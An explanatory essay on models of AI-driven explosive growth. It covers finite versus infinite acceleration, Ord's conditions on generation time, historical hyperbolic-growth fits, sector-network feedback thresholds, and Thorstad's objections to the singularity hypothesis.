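Growth can accelerate for ever even if technology improves at a perfectly steady rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show this with an economy where machines do all the work, build more machines and get better every year. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is output per unit of capital. The growth rate of output is then

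growth = g + sA − d

where g is the rate at which A improves, s is the savings rate and d is depreciation. Since A keeps rising, growth keeps rising too.

The earlier figures, s = 30%, A = 0.5 and d = 5%, gave constant growth of 10% a year. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth starts at 11%. After 69 years technology has doubled and growth is 26%. After another 69 years growth is 56%, and it eventually passes any given level. Output is still finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. After a century output is nearly 3 billion times its starting size, compared with 60,000 times if growth had stayed at 11%.

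Output stays finite because technology improves by 1% a year no matter how large the economy becomes. If the extra output paid for automated research, technology would accelerate too, and Aghion and colleagues find that output could then reach infinity. Their Type I case therefore describes an economy in which everything is automated but discovery doesn't speed up. That is possible if research has a maximum speed, as in the assembly-line example, but not if more machines always lead to more discoveries.

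Growth can also accelerate for a long time before automation is complete. In one of the paper's simulations, technology improves by 2% a year and machines take over tasks at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant. Growth speeds up for 150 years, until automation stops. The authors admit that this requires a very precise pace of automation. They also consider an AI that makes some tasks infinitely productive but not others. Those other tasks keep output finite, but growth could still accelerate if machines did them cheaply and got somewhat better at them.

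### Between exponential and infinite growth

In models of AI research, improvement usually does feed back on itself. Many of these models come down to dA/dt = kA^r, where A is now the capability of AI, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. With fixed hardware, r equals λ + φ, so the feedback threshold is at r = 1. Growth is slower than exponential below r = 1 and exponential at r = 1. At every value above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, so no value of r gives a Type I explosion.

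Infinity may be a long way off, though. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved this equation for exponents just above 1. By his formula, a quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year reaches infinity after 50 years if r = 2, after 500 years if r = 1.1, and after 5,000 years if r = 1.01. In the last case, it would still be growing at only 2.2% a year after 500 years.

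Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that the Type I explosion is missing only because modellers chose to raise A to a power. He replaces A^r with a general function, so that dA/dt = f(A). At this speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

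t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral converges, its value gives the date of a hard singularity. If it grows without limit, A is finite at every date. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because growth would otherwise stall.

The function f(A) = A log A makes growth super-exponential but doesn't satisfy the blow-up condition. Its growth rate is log A, so each doubling of A adds the same number of percentage points to it. With f(A) = A², each doubling of A doubles the growth rate. The table shows how long successive doublings take if A starts at 2.

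| dA/dt | First four doublings (years) | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | no finite total |
| A log A | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 | no finite total |
| A (log A)² | 0.72, 0.24, 0.12, 0.07 | 1.44 years |
| A² | 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.5 years |

A log A produces double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches about 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The Type I path in the report's first table has the same shape, and its growth rate rises by about 2.4 percentage points with each doubling.

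Growth that accelerates more slowly also stays finite. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting size after a year, and would never reach infinity.

Ord suggests one way AI research might follow something like A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying the two gives A log A. But the zone between exponential and infinite growth is very narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 would produce a hard singularity, while duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily bring growth down to exponential or below. Ord says that this possibility alone would be little more than an interesting footnote, which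 seems right.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

After writing down A log A, Ord discovered that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed it long before, with the same justification. Kurzweil preferred it to the power laws because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argued that double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data. Aghion and colleagues therefore read his prediction of a singularity around 2045 as a Type I event, but think Vinge was predicting a Type II explosion.

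Kurzweil also applied the idea to the economy in his 2001 essay, which described the long-term growth rate as double-exponential and implied that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Otherwise growth stayed on its old trend.

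Kurzweil later defended his forecast by arguing that GDP misses most of the value of free digital services. He estimated that Facebook was worth $287 billion to its American users in 2020, based on the time they spent on it. He may be partly right, but this argument means giving up the original forecast. If the benefits of information technology don't show up in GDP, a double exponential in computing need not produce one in measured output. It's also true that 23 years of steady growth can't rule out double-exponential growth in general, because the growth rate might take a century to double, but a claim that loose would be of little use as a forecast.

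### When improvement comes in rounds

Ord thinks finite acceleration is much more likely once one allows for the time each improvement takes. An AI system can't help build its successor until it is finished, so capability rises in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart. An engineer can ignore steps that short, but a round of AI development may take months or years.

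Suppose every round takes the same time and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It grows double-exponentially but is finite after any number of rounds, whereas in the continuous version of this equation it would reach infinity in the time of a single round. A hard singularity is impossible when rounds have a fixed length, even with larger gains, because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite total.

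It becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total, and
- capability grows without bound as the rounds go on.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that bound. If the times have a finite total and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry capability past every finite level. Ord calls the requirement that the times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known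 for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

It isn't enough for the generation time to shrink towards zero. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have no finite total, while rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, add up to two years. Exceeding one condition also can't make up for falling short of the other, as Ord illustrates with two extreme cases.

In one example, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months, but it never reaches infinity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity a little over 100 years from the start, although after a century it has risen by only about 516.

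Anybody living through these two paths would find the finite one far more explosive. The theorem proves less about the real world than it may seem to. Every physical process takes some minimum time, if only because signals have to travel, so the theorem rules out a true singularity in capability whether that minimum is a year or a microsecond. In practice, the length of the shortest feasible round matters much more than whether a minimum exists, because it determines how fast growth can get.

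### Solomonoff's four years

Ord credits the classic example of a shrinking generation time to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. When Solomonoff (1985) wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals for decades. Suppose AI takes over the work that keeps these doublings going. Each doubling then makes the artificial researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at the end of which computing speed is infinite.

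Fourteen years later, Moravec (1999) found in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the gains needn't be nearly so regular. He starts with two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. In his initial version, each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did historically. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. The same happens if people and computers both contribute, although human work dominates at first and growth looks ordinary.

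Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that knowledge still became infinite in a finite time when speed rose only with the square of knowledge. When speed rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. He found the cases in between too hard to analyse, and guessed that growth there might be faster than any computer could calculate. But one of those cases is V = W log W, which gives the double-exponential growth described above.

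The threshold is much the same if progress comes in rounds, one for each generation of machines. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... times as long as the first. Their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... times as long, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. With a first round of two years, speed would become infinite after about three years and three months.

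All these results depend on rounds that shrink towards zero length, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could achieve this. Designers have to make and test new chips, and training a model takes time even on fast hardware. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the first four still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so capability is 16 times higher after 3.75 years. After that it doubles every three months, or 16-fold every year. This is a very fast weak singularity, though strictly it is a step to a faster constant rate, reached through a few years of acceleration.

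If growth is already enormous by the time the floor binds, whether the floor matters depends on how long it is. The table shows when capability reaches a trillion times its starting level (40 doublings) for different floors.

| Shortest possible doubling | Gain before the floor binds | Growth afterwards | Year of the trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold, by year 3 | doubles every year | 41 |
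| 3 months | 16-fold, by year 3.75 | doubles every 3 months | 12.75 |
| 1 month | 32-fold, by year 3.9 | doubles every month | 6.8 |
| 1 day | 1,024-fold, just before year 4 | doubles every day | 4.1 |
| none | no limit | infinite at year 4 | just before year 4 |

With a floor of one day, the trillionfold gain comes about a month later than in a hard singularity, which makes no difference for nearly every practical purpose. A floor of three months delays the gain by almost nine years, and a floor of one year delays it by 37. Most of the growth in the unlimited model happens in the last moments before year 4, so even a moderate floor pushes most of it past that year. The objection that growth is already enormous before the floor takes effect is therefore correct for floors of days, but not for floors of months.

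A floor also has no effect if something else stops progress sooner. For example, if capability can rise only tenfold in total, AI would reach that limit before progress became fast enough for a three-month floor to matter.

### Generation time and doubling time

A doubling time combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling times are easier to measure than the length of a round, though, and a continuous process has one even if nobody can identify distinct generations.

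Suppose that every round takes a year, and that successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time halves from one round to the next, as in Solomonoff's example, falling from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. After four years, capability is up 32,768-fold. Capability remains finite at every date because each round still takes a year, although a forecaster who watched only the doubling time might well expect it to become infinite within a year or two.

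This example is a Type I explosion because the gain per round keeps rising. Suppose generation time cannot fall below some minimum. If each round then multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles at a constant rate. If each round only adds a fixed amount, percentage growth fades towards zero. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible. So even in his framework, growth that accelerates for ever requires the extra assumption that better AI systems find proportionally larger improvements in every round, despite having used up the easier ones.

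### Many loops at once

AI research contains many loops that run at different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Ord's examples span a wider range of speeds. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. A better way to train models takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

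Running loops in parallel doesn't shorten the minimum time each loop takes. If 12 teams each need a year to turn the best available system into a better one, and they start a month apart, improvements arrive every month and the curve looks smooth. But each improvement builds on a system that existed a year earlier, so a chain of ten improvements, each building on the one before, still takes ten years.

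Ord gives a continuous equation that covers this case:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Progress today depends on the capability AI had T years ago, so progress over the next T years depends only on levels AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so capability is still finite at the end of that period. The same reasoning applies to every later period of T years. It also applies to many overlapping loops, as long as none is shorter than T.

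A short loop is a problem for this argument only if it can keep improving AI without help from the slower loops. Ord doubts that any can. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside the scaffold stays the same, so the gains soon run out. Further gains then require a new model. If each year's new model left room for a tenfold gain from better scaffolding, and the scaffolding loop achieved it within a week, capability would still grow only about tenfold a year.

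This argument is plausible, but Ord supports it with examples, not measurements. Software that could quickly and repeatedly improve a model's own weights (the numbers it learns in training) would lower the floor from months to days or hours, and the table above shows how much difference that would make. Treating AI research as a single loop therefore requires finding the shortest loop that could keep going on its own, rather than averaging over all the loops.

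### What the curve measures

Intelligence has no natural scale, unlike steel, which we can measure in tonnes. Chess players, for example, compare strength using Elo ratings, which are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds that one player beats another. It is equally correct to say that chess programs have improved roughly linearly, on the Elo scale, or exponentially, on the basic measure.

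The choice of scale matters more for weak singularities than for hard ones. If A reaches infinity at some date, so does log A, and Ord concludes that the test for a hard singularity gives the same answer on many different scales. Super-exponential growth, however, can disappear when the scale changes. If A grows double-exponentially, log A grows only exponentially, and if A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly. Whether AI capability is going through a weak singularity can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Output at fixed prices has a more settled scale, which is a good reason to state forecasts in terms of output where possible.

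Some measures can even reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its reliability rises by one percentage point a month. At first it makes one mistake in every 10 tasks. After five months it makes one in 20, after nine months one in 100, and after ten months none. The number of tasks per mistake follows a hyperbola to infinity, while reliability rises in a straight line to 100%. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

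He makes the same point about a popular measure of AI progress from the research group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it too often. If this time horizon went to infinity, AI could complete tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, but it might still learn inefficiently or lack creativity. Unlimited computing efficiency would also leave gaps in AI's abilities, because current training works best where a computer can check the answers, which isn't possible for many kinds of work.

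### Where the acceleration would end

Ord doesn't expect any of these curves to continue for ever. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Progress might stop well before it reaches those limits, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can't take it further, or because the AI system that began the process had a defect that its successors couldn't overcome. One can easily add such a ceiling to the equations by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and grows until it cancels further progress, as overcrowding eventually stops a growing population.

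Ord describes a plausible four-phase path for growth when generation time has a minimum and capability has a maximum. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches its maximum.

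On this path the acceleration is only temporary, so it is not a Type I explosion. It is a step to a faster rate if the fast exponential phase lasts, and a level gain if it doesn't. That phase could be short. At 16-fold growth a year, the rate set by a floor of three months, AI would use up room for a trillionfold improvement in ten years. The faster the new rate, the more room for improvement it needs to count as lasting. For the 16-fold rate to last a century, there would have to be room for improvement by a factor of roughly 10^120, which is implausible.

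Ord regards finite super-exponential growth as the default outcome in models that include generation times, if the feedback is strong enough to cause an explosion at all. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that the feedback probably won't be that strong, although he still finds an explosion credible. He thinks much depends on whether AI advances mainly through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or through rare new ideas like the one behind neural networks. He didn't think models had yet shown they could produce such ideas.

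Ord also expects a delay between an explosion in capability and any explosion in output. A superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would be like an extraordinarily bright graduate who still had to learn how particular companies work and build trust. Some of the experience it needed could come only from events that had not yet happened. He guesses that reaching the level of senior staff could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If so, output would have a much longer generation time than software, and could grow at a modest pace for years after AI research had reached its fastest rate.

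## The case for growth that heads towards infinity

The argument for a hard singularity uses the same idea production function as the argument for a permanent step, but with more favourable exponents. If research gets harder slowly enough, AI systems that do their own research more than make up for the growing difficulty, and each improvement speeds up the next.

### Above the feedback threshold

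When AI does all the research on AI, the idea production function becomes, as before,

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ)

Suppose that compute, C, is fixed, and write r for λ + φ. The growth rate of A, the efficiency of the software, is then proportional to A^(r − 1). Above the threshold r − 1 is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. The solution is

A = A₀ (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(r − 1)), where t* = 1/((r − 1) g₀)

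A₀ is the starting level of A, and g₀ is its starting growth rate. The bracket shrinks to zero at t*, when A becomes infinite. The growth rate at time t is g₀/(1 − t/t*), so it is twice g₀ halfway to t* and ten times g₀ 90% of the way there.

To express this in years, we need a starting pace. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, which is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The table assumes that AI takes over at this pace.

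| λ + φ | Years to infinity | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the threshold) | never | 6.3 | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2 times the start |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 1.82 | 1.76 | 32 times |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.909 | 1,000 times |

Just above the threshold, a hard singularity is difficult to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. At r = 1.1, the thousandfold gain comes less than two years earlier than it would under exponential growth, and the growth rate has only doubled by then. At r = 2, the same gain comes only hours before the model reaches infinity. The dates also depend on the starting pace. If handing research over to AI immediately made it ten times as fast, every date would arrive in a tenth of the time. More chips would also bring the dates forward.

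Past growth rates can be used to test which side of the threshold a field is on. When people do the research, long-run growth is λ/(1 − φ) times the growth of research effort, and that ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the loop explodes in the conventional model if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. This test doesn't require separate estimates of the two exponents, but it assumes that future exponents will resemble past ones.

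The case also rests on chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 50% for software (the fastest loop), 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production (the slowest).

### When machines do research and production

Aghion and colleagues worked out three ways for the whole economy to reach a Type II explosion.

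In the simplest, machines do all the research while people still produce the goods. The machines are capital, K, and new knowledge follows dA/dt = K A^φ. People invest a constant share of output, which is proportional to A. With convenient units and no depreciation, the two growth rates are

growth of A = (K/A) × A^φ

growth of K = A/K

If A and K grew at the same rate, A/K would stay constant, and so would the growth rate of K. But with φ above zero, the growth rate of A would rise, so the two rates could not stay equal. A cannot grow more slowly than K either, so it must grow faster. When the two growth rates are multiplied, the fractions cancel and leave A^φ. Since the growth rate of A is the larger one, its square exceeds A^φ, so the rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). By the argument in the previous section, if the growth rate of A rises at least as fast as a positive power of A, then A reaches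 infinity at a finite date.

This proof works only if φ is above zero. Most economy-wide estimates of φ are below zero, so automating research alone probably wouldn't be enough. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production robustly raises the growth rate, while automating research speeds up the transformation but may not produce it on its own.

The second case allows both kinds of automation, and neither has to be complete. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, b their share of research tasks, and σ the power of A in the production of goods. With a constant population, output reaches infinity at a finite date if

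σ/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

Suppose σ = 1 and φ = −2, which is near Jones's reading of the US data. If machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, they need to do more than 75% of each for growth to head towards infinity. If they do 90% of production, 30% of research is enough. More automation in production can make up for very steep diminishing returns in research because production has its own feedback loop, in which output buys more machines and those machines produce more output.

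The formula assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each task keeps a constant share of spending however cheap it becomes. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, Aghion and colleagues find that machines must do all of them for growth to head towards infinity.

Their last case begins with superintelligence, where intelligence at cognitive tasks improves itself and becomes infinite at a finite date. But the economy also needs physical tasks, so unlimited intelligence directly raises output fairly little. It produces an output singularity only if it can also keep raising productivity at physical tasks. If a physical law caps that productivity, output stays finite.

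Aghion and colleagues also describe how economic incentives could slow growth. Suppose machines do the first step of every innovation and people do the second. If new products replace old ones almost at once, people earn nothing from their part of the work, so they stop doing it and growth tapers off.

Later papers generalize the explosive result. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), machines gradually take over a rising share of tasks, and once that share passes a threshold, technology and output both go to infinity in finite time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines how steeply returns to research would have to diminish to prevent this. Under published estimates for US productivity, diminishing returns prevent explosive growth only if doubling all the other inputs raises output by no more than about 60%. The paper calls this unlikely, but notes that there is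 little evidence on returns to scale in an economy so different from today's.

### The long-run record

Hyperbolic growth appears in historical data as well as in models. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and dated its singularity to Friday 13 November 2026.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until food is scarce again. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population is proportional to technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, so population follows a hyperbola. In the idea production function, this corresponds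 to setting λ and φ to 1 and replacing AI researchers with people.

In Kremer's population estimates, which go back a million years, growth tended to be faster when there were more people. He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, they had denser populations and better tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

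David Roodman (2020) did something similar with output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted equation's median date for infinite output was 2047.

The obvious objection is that the acceleration stopped. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. A hyperbola that passes through 3 billion people in 1960 and reaches infinity in November 2026 gives 7.5 billion for 2000, when the true figure was 6.1 billion, and 29 billion for 2020, when it was 7.8 billion. Von Foerster's date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

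Supporters reply that growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer produced more researchers. They say AI would restore this link, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more artificial researchers on them. This explains the slowdown well, and it is why the historical record matters to the debate. But it also shows that a feedback loop can run for thousands of years and then fail for a reason outside the model.

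The early data are weak as well. Population figures for 10,000 BCE are informed guesses, and estimates of ancient output mostly assume incomes near subsistence, so the output series largely repeats the population series. Hanson's sequence of exponential modes describes the same history with two sudden jumps in the growth rate. The record is good evidence that growth can accelerate a great deal, but it does little to show whether the acceleration was hyperbolic.

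### A network of research sectors

Davidson and colleagues made the most detailed recent case in a May 2026 paper. Their model has separate sectors for software, hardware and general technology, whereas earlier models mostly treated technology as one quantity. An advance in one sector can raise the productivity of research in another. For example, AI companies use Nvidia's chips to train better models, and chip designers use AI to design better chips.

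This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI and chips supply more research effort, which improves AI and chips further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and research. The authors say growth can become explosive only if a dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output.

The condition depends only on labour's share of income, the diminishing returns in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

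Halperin's interview with Benzell and Fradkin includes figures for diminishing returns and the method behind them. Hardware has improved by about 40% a year, while the number of people working on it has grown by about 8% a year. Dividing 8 by 40 gives 0.2, where zero would mean no diminishing returns. The figure is about 1 for software and 3 for the economy as a whole. The feedback threshold is exactly 1, so software by itself is a borderline case, while hardware's returns diminish slowly enough to meet the threshold comfortably.

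If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the authors find that growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%. A stripped-down calculation with the same ingredients shows how the number can be so low. Suppose AI does a share f of tasks everywhere, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. Effective labour then rises by f% in every sector, and in the long run

- chips get 5f% better, because 1% more hardware research yields 1/0.2 = 5% better hardware;
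- software gets f% more efficient, because 1/1 = 1;
- output rises by 1.5f%, which buys 1.5f% more chips.

The last figure has two parts. The additional labour in production raises output by f% once investment in ordinary capital has caught up. General technology also improves by f/3%, which investment amplifies to a 0.5f% rise in output when labour's share of income is two thirds.

Altogether, a 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further 7.5f% increase. Each increase is larger than the last if 7.5f is above 1, which means f is above about 13%.

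Hardware accounts for two thirds of this feedback. It matters even more in the full calibration, where automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. A feedback loop that returns half of each increase eventually doubles the original effect (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), and one that returns nine tenths multiplies it by ten. Davidson and colleagues find that the long-run growth rate would double if AI did 8% of tasks. Below the 13% threshold, the growth rate rises permanently, possibly by a lot. The same model can therefore produce a weak or a hard singularity, with only a few percentage points of automation between them.

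In the paper's simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified calculation, fully automating software research returns exactly 1% for each 1%, which only just reaches the threshold. The 5% automation in hardware adds 0.25, and production and general technology together add 0.075, which brings the total to about 1.3, above the threshold.

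The result is sensitive to the figure for diminishing returns in software. If that figure were 2 instead of 1, the total would fall to about 0.8 and there would be no explosion. Doubling the hardware figure would still leave the total at 1.2, above the threshold, because AI does so little of the hardware research in this scenario.

Fradkin raised the serious objection that the estimates credit all the progress in chips to hardware researchers, although design software and much else from outside the industry contributed. The estimates therefore leave out spillovers, which are the paper's subject. Halperin agreed, and said that a proper estimate would find stronger diminishing returns within each sector. If the true returns to research were half the measured ones in every sector, the 13% threshold in the simplified calculation would rise to about 24%. But the spillovers could also favor an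 explosion, because help from other sectors is itself a link in the network, and AI could strengthen it.

Crossing the threshold doesn't determine when output would reach infinity either. According to the paper, it may take many decades if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

Their most important qualification concerns bottlenecks. The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both use Cobb-Douglas production, in which tasks that only people can do cannot hold back everything else. If such tasks can hold back the rest, each additional AI worker contributes less as AI labour becomes abundant, and AI-driven growth trails off. They accept that these bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag.

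This shifts the question to the speed of automation, which is much harder to measure than labour's share of income. A reader of the abstract could easily miss how much depends on "sufficiently fast". The authors call their finding a statement about possibility. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he sees a 10–15% chance of things getting "really crazy" before 2030, and that the paper is partly about that case. He put the chance at 50–80% for the years between 2035 and 2050.

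### What the infinite date means

Modellers who derive a date for infinite growth claim only that their model fits for a limited period and must have stopped working by that date. Roodman's model reached infinity in 2047, which he read as a sign that the world economy is unstable and can take off, not as a prediction for that year.

The date is also sensitive to r. If software efficiency is initially tripling each year, infinity is four and a half years away when r = 1.2 and 18 years away when r = 1.05. No current estimate of the exponents is precise enough to distinguish between these two values. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* similarly objects that the standard equation gives a single date without showing how uncertain it is or how a delay in deploying new systems would change it.

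How much growth accelerates before the model fails depends on how far software can improve. If software can improve by a factor of M in total, the growth rate rises by a factor of M^(r − 1) along the way. With fixed hardware, M = 1,000 and r = 1.1, the growth rate doubles and then falls towards zero. Although the equation belongs to the hard class, the result is a one-time gain in the level of software.

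With r = 2 and the same room for improvement, growth would end up a thousand times as fast, and efficiency would triple about every nine hours. No laboratory could train and test new models at that pace, so Ord's requirement that development rounds keep getting shorter would fail before growth got that fast, and growth would level out.

In practice, a "hard singularity" would therefore look like a weak one or a level gain to anyone who examined the whole curve afterwards. Below the threshold, the growing difficulty of research keeps growth finite, and the equation gives the resulting growth rate. Above the threshold, that difficulty is not enough to keep growth finite, and the outcome depends on outside limits such as chip supply, training time and the room for better software. Someone who thinks λ + φ is well above 1 needs estimates of those limits far more than an estimate of when the equation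 reaches infinity.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against such forecasts. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration, so many of his arguments do not apply to a weak singularity in output.

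In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence heads to infinity in a year and a half. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and by month 17.9 the total gain is a thousandfold. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that the usual arguments provide little. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, assumed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He is right, and an argument for sustained growth needs data from later in the field's development.

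Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the problems. Aghion and colleagues say much the same about fishing: AI may be a better fisherman, but it doesn't restock the pond. (Both allow for one exception. Human researchers spend years mastering what others have already discovered, and AI could do this far more easily.)

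This argument against a hard singularity is incomplete because the models already include rising difficulty, as Thorstad acknowledges for some of them. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the research effort that AI adds.

His criticism of Bostrom shows why the size matters. Bostrom's equation is

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom supposed that constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance had fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. Once AI supplies effort in proportion to its own capacity, the rate of improvement is proportional to capacity squared, so growth is hyperbolic.

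Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. In chips, his best example of ideas getting harder to find, each doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that the corrected assumptions wouldn't support even exponential growth. This doesn't follow from the 18-fold figure alone, because doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, so the research needed for each additional transistor still fell enormously. The correction lowers Bostrom's exponent from 2 to about 1.8, well above the threshold of 1, and chips remain the sector where the feedback looks strongest.

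His conclusion therefore depends on another argument, that intelligence rises much more slowly than the capacity of the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

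This is Thorstad's strongest point, although part of it depends on the choice of scale, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. He also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance improves exponentially. METR's time horizon has since become a candidate. According to Halperin, it had doubled about every seven months for six years.

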